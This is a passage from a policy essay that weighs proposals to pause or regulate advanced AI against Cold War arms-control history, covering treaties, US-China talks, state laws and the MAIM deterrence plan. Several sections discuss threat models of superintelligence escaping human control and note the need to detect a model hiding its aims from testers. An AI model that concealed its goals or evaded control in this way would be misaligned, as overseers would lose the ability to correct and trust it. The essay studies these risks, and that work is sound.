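Miotti claims that no country has an interest in anyone, "including itself", developing a technology that could overpower every government. Schelling and Halperin, whom he does not mention, also start from a common interest between enemies. His historical example supports his case less well. People also doubted nuclear non-proliferation, he writes, yet no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But deterrence probably explains much of that restraint, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states keep their arsenals, whereas a ban on superintelligence would leave nobody with it.

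In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), as a priority for the next Congress.

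### The case for managing the race

The historian Niall Ferguson shares much of the alarm. He warns of "grave danger of destruction at the hands of an alien intelligence", but he proposes détente. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of American companies and the other between the United States and China. Ferguson considers the second more dangerous, mainly because of Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026. Mythos had found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

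Ferguson compares the months after Mythos to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He argues that Chinese leaders have reason to fear a crippling cyberattack that they could not answer. That danger grows the longer they wait, so they might move first by taking control of the waters around Taiwan and of TSMC, the company that makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. This is Schelling's fear of surprise attack, although Ferguson does not use the term crisis stability.

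Ferguson proposes two agreements. In the first, AI companies would commit to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. In the second, the United States and China, which hold a duopoly on advanced AI, would set up a non-proliferation regime for models at the level of Mythos. He does not draft terms for either, and the second may come too late. He cites Anthropic's estimate that open-source developers and foreign rivals would match Mythos within six to 18 months, and the six-month mark passed in October 2026. Countries outside the duopoly could also repeat Alva Myrdal's complaint that the strongest powers make rules for everyone else while they keep competing.

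In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) start from the argument that AI laboratories can now alter global security faster than governments can design regulations, and that a laboratory's decision to release a model can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. The arms controllers of 1961 did not need to consider such private actors, because governments owned the missiles.

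Muhammad Amir, who studies international relations at Deakin University, rejects a pause altogether in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. He argues against the version he considers strongest, a coordinated slowdown of the most capable systems that begins when they cross agreed thresholds. He argues that governments associate AI with survival and military advantage, so neither Washington nor Beijing would slow down without proof that the other had too. He points out that within a year of the United States restricting chip exports, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for Huawei phones. When the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its best models in June 2026, the company noted that rival systems could already reproduce the flaw that had worried officials.

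The June episode also counts against Amir's claim that the world may have lost the power to stop AI's advance, since a single government department took the leading models offline. But the order applied to only one company, and it only stopped people from using the models, which is easier than stopping the research behind them.

Instead of a pause, Amir recommends restraints that benefit each side whatever the other does, which he calls self-enforcing. One is a rule that a human must authorize any use of lethal force, since an army whose machines escalate without permission endangers itself first. Another is a direct line between major powers for crises that automated systems set off. His claim that such restraints enforce themselves is plausible when a machine's error would mainly hurt its owner, but it fails for the drone swarms that Altmann and Sauer describe. There, each side would want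 the rule only if the other followed it too, which is the situation Amir hoped to avoid. He also makes a pause sound more dependent on trust than it has to be. The nuclear test moratorium did not rest on trust, though each side needed a way to notice when the other resumed testing.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

China and the United States have begun to discuss the risks of AI, though only in general terms. In September 2026 they held a first AI dialogue as part of trade negotiations, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). At the end of Xi Jinping's subsequent state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold the next round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum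 on crisis communication between their armed forces, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general. The talks therefore cover ordinary AI, and their name does not imply that either government accepts the warnings about systems beyond human control. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

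On 10 November Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides would share methods of testing models. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a fuller text of the same story, reported that in September Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

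Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". The same day he said he would not allow strong regulations that suppress the technology. Bessent then gave his account of an understanding on human involvement in military decisions. Neither Trump nor Bessent described a separate session of the dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or a procedure for the incident channel, so it remains unclear whether officials held the November round. Three days before the summit, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. AsiaOne reports that the new limits cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. It also reports that Trump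 and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. It does not limit any model or weapon. Schelling and Halperin would still have counted it as arms control, because they included arrangements that help enemies avoid a war caused by misunderstanding.

### Incremental regulation

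Incremental regulation lets AI development continue but requires measures such as testing, reporting and audits, which legislators can tighten over time. It has advanced further than the other approaches discussed here because it needs no agreement with a rival.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, issue a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about any critical safety incident within 15 days. They may not punish employees who warn of serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold and also requires published frameworks, but it allows only 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million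 for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce any large-scale risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The act does not apply to AI used only for military purposes.

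American federal policy is much lighter. In an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, Trump asked some companies to submit powerful models for a voluntary review 30 days before release. Ferguson notes that the White House has also told Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts advising the state's governor, defended the gradual approach. It argued that nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules and that transparency would produce the evidence for better ones. People who want a halt can reply that evidence from minor incidents may arrive too late to prevent a catastrophe. Neither state law sets a ceiling on what a model can do. A company could publish its framework, report every incident on time and still lawfully build superintelligence. The European Commission could keep a model off the European market,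 but it could not stop a company from training one in Texas.

### How the proposals fit the categories of 1961

The table below compares proposals to pause or regulate AI on the points that distinguished disarmament from arms control in 1961. A pause may not be equivalent to disarmament, or regulation to arms control, and none of the proposals' supporters uses these labels in Bull's sense.

| Proposal | What it limits | Reciprocal? | End point | Closest category |
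|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4 | Among laboratories | At least six months | Moratorium |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | Scientific consensus and public support | Preventive prohibition |
| MIRI treaty | Large training runs, chips, research | Yes, with pressure on outsiders | When development is safe | Preventive prohibition, with some disarmament |
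| Sanders-Casar bill | Superintelligence and its precursors | No | None for the ban | Domestic prohibition |
| Non-proliferation of Mythos-level models | Spread of advanced models | Between the US and China | None | Arms control |
| Human approval of lethal force | Military use of AI | Desirable but not required | None | Arms control if rivals agree on it |
| US-China incident channel | Nothing | Yes | None | Arms control in Schelling's broad sense |
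| SB 53, RAISE Act, EU AI Act | How companies develop and release models | No | None | Domestic regulation |

The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have left existing systems in place, and OpenAI would have continued selling GPT-4. A similar pause between the United States and China would closely resemble the nuclear test moratorium, which Schelling counted as arms control.

A ban on superintelligence would be preventive, like the ban on blinding lasers, because superintelligence does not exist yet. In one respect, this makes it easier to accept than the disarmament Noel-Baker wanted, since no country would have to give up a weapon its defence already relied on. But governments would be giving up much more than they did with the lasers. Scher contrasts the $10 billion market for CFCs, the chemicals that an international treaty restricted in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, with Nvidia's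 stock market value of $4 trillion. The comparison is rough, because market size and company value are different measures, but there is still a real difference in what is at stake.

MIRI's treaty comes closer to disarmament than the word "pause" implies. Scher likens closing a data centre to scrapping warheads under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties. His draft would let people keep using existing models, but only because he believed in August 2025 that nobody had yet trained a dangerous one. If someone had, he said, the treaty would have to draw the line elsewhere. Negotiators who considered Mythos dangerous might therefore have to decide whether Anthropic should delete it, and deletion would plainly be disarmament.

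Domestic law falls outside both categories. Bull defined arms control as restraint that states exercise internationally, and neither California's rules nor the Sanders-Casar bill would bind Chinese laboratories. If Congress passed the bill and China carried on, the result would be closer to the unilateral disarmament that Erich Fromm defended in 1960, although the United States would be giving up future systems rather than existing ones. Yet an AI treaty would depend on domestic law far more than the nuclear treaties did. Eisenhower could stop nuclear tests by ordering his own officials to stop, but a president who agreed to an AI pause would need legal power over private companies. Laws like SB 53 at least establish who those companies are and what they must disclose.

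Some proposals combine the two traditions. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* (2024) draws on both the Baruch Plan of 1946 and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced the agreements of 1972. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would have given up its atomic bombs, an international authority would have controlled atomic energy, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union rejected it. The SALT agreements required much less and let each side check the other's compliance with its own satellites. ControlAI suggests starting with modest measures in the spirit of SALT, such as shared technical standards and outside audits, and moving to a more ambitious plan once these have built trust.

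That sequence is slow, since the superpowers took 26 years to get from the Baruch Plan to the first SALT agreements. Miotti, ControlAI's founder, now believes that monitoring may become impossible within a few years, which would leave little time for a preliminary stage. The Soviet refusal also counts against Ferguson's expectation that China will negotiate because it is behind. The Soviet Union was behind in 1946 too, and it preferred to build its own bomb. Ferguson himself observes that Moscow did not feel ready to limit its missiles until it had caught up.

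Anthropic's position also combines a pause with regulation. According to Amir, the company has argued that laboratories and governments may need mechanisms, agreed in advance, to slow or halt development when AI crosses certain thresholds, until safeguards catch up. Regulation would continue before and after any such pause. But in a statement of 14 May 2026, which Ferguson quotes, Anthropic also urged the United States to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China. The two aims are partly compatible, because a country with a year's lead can slow down for several months without being overtaken. They conflict if the pause depends on China's agreement, since Beijing has little reason to sign a pause that would preserve an American lead.

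## What the choice depends on: the source of danger, verification and timing

People who want to halt advanced AI and people who want to manage the race mostly fear the same catastrophes. They disagree about where the danger comes from, what inspectors could catch, what small agreements lead to, and whether governments ever act in time. Evidence could narrow each disagreement.

### The rival or the system

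Arms control assumes that both sides can safely hold some number of weapons. Each superpower could tolerate the other's 1,000 warheads because a warhead does nothing until someone launches it. People who expect humans to lose control of superintelligence think no level of it is safe, even for the country that owns it.

The best-known plan for dealing with both dangers is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that a state racing to build superintelligence threatens its rivals because everyone may die if the state loses control of it, and the state can dominate everyone else if it keeps control. Rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it is finished, and if every government knows this,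 none should dare to start. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

The threat escalates in steps. Spies would first find out what a rival was building. Hackers or bribed insiders could then quietly spoil a training run or make chips fail. If that did not work, a state could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, hit the site with missiles. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks one that only runs consumer services. They also suggest an understanding not to fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. They dismiss a moratorium without verification as "toothless", but they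 share much of its supporters' fear, because they consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people let AI systems improve AI at full speed.

Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organization, thinks the MAIM plan describes a world that is unlikely to exist. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", and in some fields long before others. No single step would give one country a monopoly or make it clear when the other should strike. He also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of sites on the other's territory without nuclear weapons. His main objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which held when neither side could gain by striking first. By the standard of crisis stability he is right. A government that expects sabotage has reason to hide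 its work, hurry or attack first, and a misread training run could do the same damage as a faulty radar warning. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He would also disperse and harden data centres, which the MAIM plan asks governments not to do.

The political scientist James Fearon questions whether AI could give anyone a decisive advantage. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that even very advanced AI would not let a country safely disarm a nuclear rival, because the country could never rehearse the attack and the rival could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that a mistaken fear of such an attack could still start a war, since leaders act on what they believe.

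Mythos fits Mazarr's picture fairly well. The model gave Anthropic a large advantage in one field, hacking, and the company expected others to catch up fairly soon. But even a short lead might frighten a rival government. Mazarr's argument also addresses only the fear of a rival. Even if capability grows gradually, it could still lead to a system that nobody can control.

The most important finding would be a reliable way to tell whether a model more capable than its testers is hiding its aims. If such a method kept working with each new generation of models, rivals could hold powerful AI under agreed limits, as they held nuclear warheads. If the methods kept failing as models improved, a lead in AI would be worth little and the case for a halt would be much stronger.

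### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) share the assumption of people who favour racing that superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power. They argue that this power is also what makes a race so dangerous. Rivals might go to war to stop the project. A system able to defeat every army would be a disaster if it escaped control. If it stayed under control, the few people who commanded it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. A government that understood these dangers would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only if it expected its rival to.

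Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Supporters of racing often assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. The table gives the payoffs for the United States, and China's are the mirror image. The trust dilemma uses Katzke and Futerman's numbers. The prisoner's dilemma uses the same numbers except for the 12, which is invented.

| Outcome | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
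|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 10 | 10 |
| Only the United States races | 2 | 12 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| Only China races | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that *p* is the chance that China holds back. In the trust dilemma, the United States should hold back too if:

10 × *p* > 2 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*)

This is true whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%, so Americans would not need to trust China very much. In the prisoner's dilemma, the 2 becomes a 12 and no value of *p* is high enough.

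However, the low threshold depends on questionable numbers. Being at China's mercy is scored at 0, only slightly worse than a race between the two countries, at 1. If American leaders scored being at China's mercy at −50, they would need to be about 86% sure of Chinese restraint. They might also reject the score of 2 for building superintelligence alone, because a government confident that it could control the technology would expect to gain a great deal from doing so.

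Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which racing is the better choice. An American government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. If it considers both outcomes equally terrible, it builds. But if an agreement cut the chance of China building it to 5%, the same government would choose not to build. The decision therefore depends heavily on how well inspection works.

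### What inspectors could see

Nuclear inspectors could measure physical things. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two looked identical from the outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can do this for an AI model. Researchers can examine a network's inner workings, but the results are not yet conclusive enough to satisfy experts in general.

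Hardware is easier to monitor. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialized chips, in buildings that satellites can photograph. Chips could also report roughly where they are. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a chip that measures how long signals take to reach it from several known landmarks. This places it within tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. Tamper-evident cameras could then confirm that registered chips had stayed in their data centre. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It reports that one of them, a 2023 study by Baker, concludes that verifying an AI treaty might become no harder than verifying nuclear ones. Inspectors would have to concentrate on things like chips, and engineers would have to develop the methods ahead of time.

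Inspectors would have much more trouble detecting ideas. The LessWrong post *Nuclear arms treaties happened AFTER nukes had been demonstrated* (2026) points out that a better algorithm leaves no physical trace, and that a frontier training run can look like ordinary cloud computing to anyone without close access. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a 2023 essay, argues that better algorithms could quickly undermine a ban, citing an estimate that in computer vision the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months. If frontier models improved at that rate, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, in about five years. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that such savings, or a way to spread training over many small sites, would make a superintelligence project harder to detect.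 A finished model is also easy to copy, unlike enriched uranium.

Inspection can reveal too much as well as too little. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), the technology investor Charles Ferguson warns that inspection would invite espionage, because each power guards its own AI systems and tries to penetrate the other's. He considers reliable verification nearly impossible. He discloses stakes in Nvidia and several AI companies, which a pause could hurt. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contributed to Kreps and colleagues, similarly place AI in general in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses are so entangled that inspectors would see a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognizable, for example with watermarks or separate hardware.

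Katzke and Futerman use Volpe and Vaynman's earlier research to argue that superintelligence is an exception, because no economy depends on it yet and a country could keep its largest training clusters separate from its military computers. Their argument is plausible for the final stage of a project, but less so for the years of ordinary commercial research before it.

Governments could test these claims without signing a treaty. One team would try to hide a large training run in a registered data centre while a team of inspectors tried to find it. The inspectors would need to find the run before it ended in most trials, because finding it later would be too late to prevent a breakout.

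### Whether China would cheat

Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia, and the physicist Michael Hochberg believe that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they argue that American law would hold American companies to a treaty while the Communist Party made sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They add that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down. They compare the cheating they expect with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's record on nuclear agreements.

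The difference between the two legal systems is real, and any treaty would have to allow for it. The claim about Chinese intentions has less support. Dodge and Hochberg infer it from China's conduct in trade and from its politics, and cite no evidence of a plan to cheat on AI. They also argue that inspection is nearly hopeless because one model can write a legal brief in the morning and draft a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". That is a strong objection to policing how people use AI, but a weaker one to limiting how much computation developers use to train it. (By the authors' own account, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument.)

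Their alternative also needs some of the monitoring they doubt. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips, and think this could preserve America's advantage for up to ten years. To enforce the ban, officials would have to know where chips go, which is also the first thing a treaty inspector would need to know. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that America and its allies control the supply of chips, whereas inspectors would have to work inside China. Smuggling is a problem for both approaches. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men over an alleged scheme to disguise the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips.

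The best reply is that a government will cheat only if the gain is worth the risk. In a trust dilemma, a government that believes its rival is complying has no reason to cheat, so inspectors don't have to catch every violation, as long as each side stays confident enough that the other is complying. But this argument holds only if Chinese leaders believe that superintelligence would endanger them too. Nor does it apply to a model like Mythos, which would be more useful to its owner if nobody else had one. An agreement on such models would depend almost entirely on verification.

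Some violations are much easier to detect than others, as two Soviet cases show. After signing the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which provides for no inspections, the Soviet Union built an enormous secret programme. Western governments learned its true scale only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. The Soviet Union also began building a large radar in Siberia that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. American satellites found it in 1983, before it was operating, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation and tore it down. A giant data centre, like the radar, would be harder to hide than a new training method, which could be developed in secret as the biological weapons were.

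### Whether partial limits grow

Supporters of incremental regulation hope that weak rules will lead to stronger ones, while supporters of a halt worry that weak rules will take the place of stronger ones.

The ban on chemical weapons grew out of a narrower limit. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but countries could still make and store them, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The 1972 convention banned biological weapons outright and committed its members to keep negotiating about chemical ones. In 1993 governments signed a treaty that banned chemical weapons too and created an inspectorate, which confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile in 2023. But moving from a ban on use to a ban on possession took 68 years, during which Iraq killed thousands of people with gas.

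*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* uses a different example, the nuclear test moratorium of 1958, which it describes as later becoming law in the treaty of 1963. This example is less convincing, because the Soviet Union had already broken the moratorium and the treaty still allowed underground tests. The superpowers carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing it. The treaty probably weakened the pressure for a complete ban by ending most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, much as Alva Myrdal complained.

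The essay's author opposes a long pause and considers it dangerous for limits to grow. In 2011 Germany shut down some of its nuclear reactors for what was meant to be three months, but the closure became part of a permanent phase-out. The author expects an AI pause to be just as hard to end, because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe. As training became cheaper, governments might need a global police state to maintain the pause.

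New START shows that limits can also disappear. The 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, compared with 6,000 under its 1991 predecessor. It expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, Mamrov (2026) notes in *Гатилов*, a report for the Russian state broadcaster. The United States said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026; roughly, "How America's 'better' became the enemy of the good").

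Two days after New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue. In late September the Kremlin was still saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, found no date and no commitment to limit weapons. Much of this account comes from Russian officials and media. Russia had itself suspended its participation in the treaty, including inspections, in 2023.

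For decades, modest limits led to lower ones, but this stopped when relations broke down, as Bull and Gray would have predicted. The American attempt to get a wider treaty has so far produced none, which is a warning against rejecting a small AI agreement while waiting for a complete one.

How legislators respond to the reports required by laws like California's SB 53 should show whether partial rules for AI lead to stronger ones. If serious incidents lead legislators to restrict what companies may build, partial rules will have worked as a first step. If companies instead cite their compliance as proof that further rules are unnecessary, and models keep improving for several more years, supporters of a halt will have been right to worry.

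### Acting before a disaster

The main objection in the LessWrong post *Nuclear arms treaties happened AFTER nukes had been demonstrated* is that the treaties came after Hiroshima had shown everyone what an atomic bomb does, while a pause on AI would have to begin before superintelligence exists. The danger is hard to explain, and leading researchers still disagree about it.

Governments have sometimes banned weapons in advance, as they did with blinding lasers. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 prohibits military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on a continent where nobody had deployed weapons, and it lets members inspect one another's stations at any time. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, where no country had stationed any.

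These bans show that states sometimes act in advance, but they are a weak precedent for superintelligence. Governments already knew what nuclear weapons could do, and in 1962 an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific had damaged satellites and put out street lights in Hawaii. They also knew that lasers could blind people. In each case they gave up a new use of a familiar danger and lost little. A missile on the ground, for instance, could do nearly everything that a bomb in orbit could. But nobody has seen a superintelligence, and governments expect large profits and military benefits from the research that leads to it.

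In 1974 biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because of an uncertain danger, although no accident had happened. They resumed within a few years under safety rules. The 2023 pause letter called for roughly the same approach from AI laboratories, but the biologists had far less money at stake.

A demonstration does not guarantee a treaty either. Hatz cites research by Zaidi and Dafoe on the years from 1944 to 1951, when the shock of the bomb led governments to consider plans that would normally have seemed naive. The boldest, the Baruch Plan, still failed. Boudreaux, in the same review, argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. If so, AI agreements may depend less on a shocking event than on whether the United States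 and China feel equally vulnerable.

Hatz also lists where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. AI is software that changes faster than diplomats can negotiate, private companies lead its development, and the world has no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz still finds the comparison useful because it supplies ideas such as deterrence, as well as examples of failure and precedents for bold proposals, none of which require the two technologies to be closely alike. Deterrence works on the people who control a weapon, so it offers no protection against a system that nobody controls. This difference may matter more than the others for the choice between limits and a ban.

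Timing also depends on how fast AI progresses. Mazarr expects a series of limited incidents, such as an attack on infrastructure, an attempt to make a pathogen, or a model that causes serious harm on its own. If capability grows as gradually as he thinks, governments will probably get warnings that they can survive and learn from, but if it jumps, the first clear warning could come from a system that people can no longer stop. If the United States and China agreed to significant sacrifices before any such incident, that would be the best evidence that states can act in time. So far their preventive promises, such as the 2024 statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, have required them to give up little.
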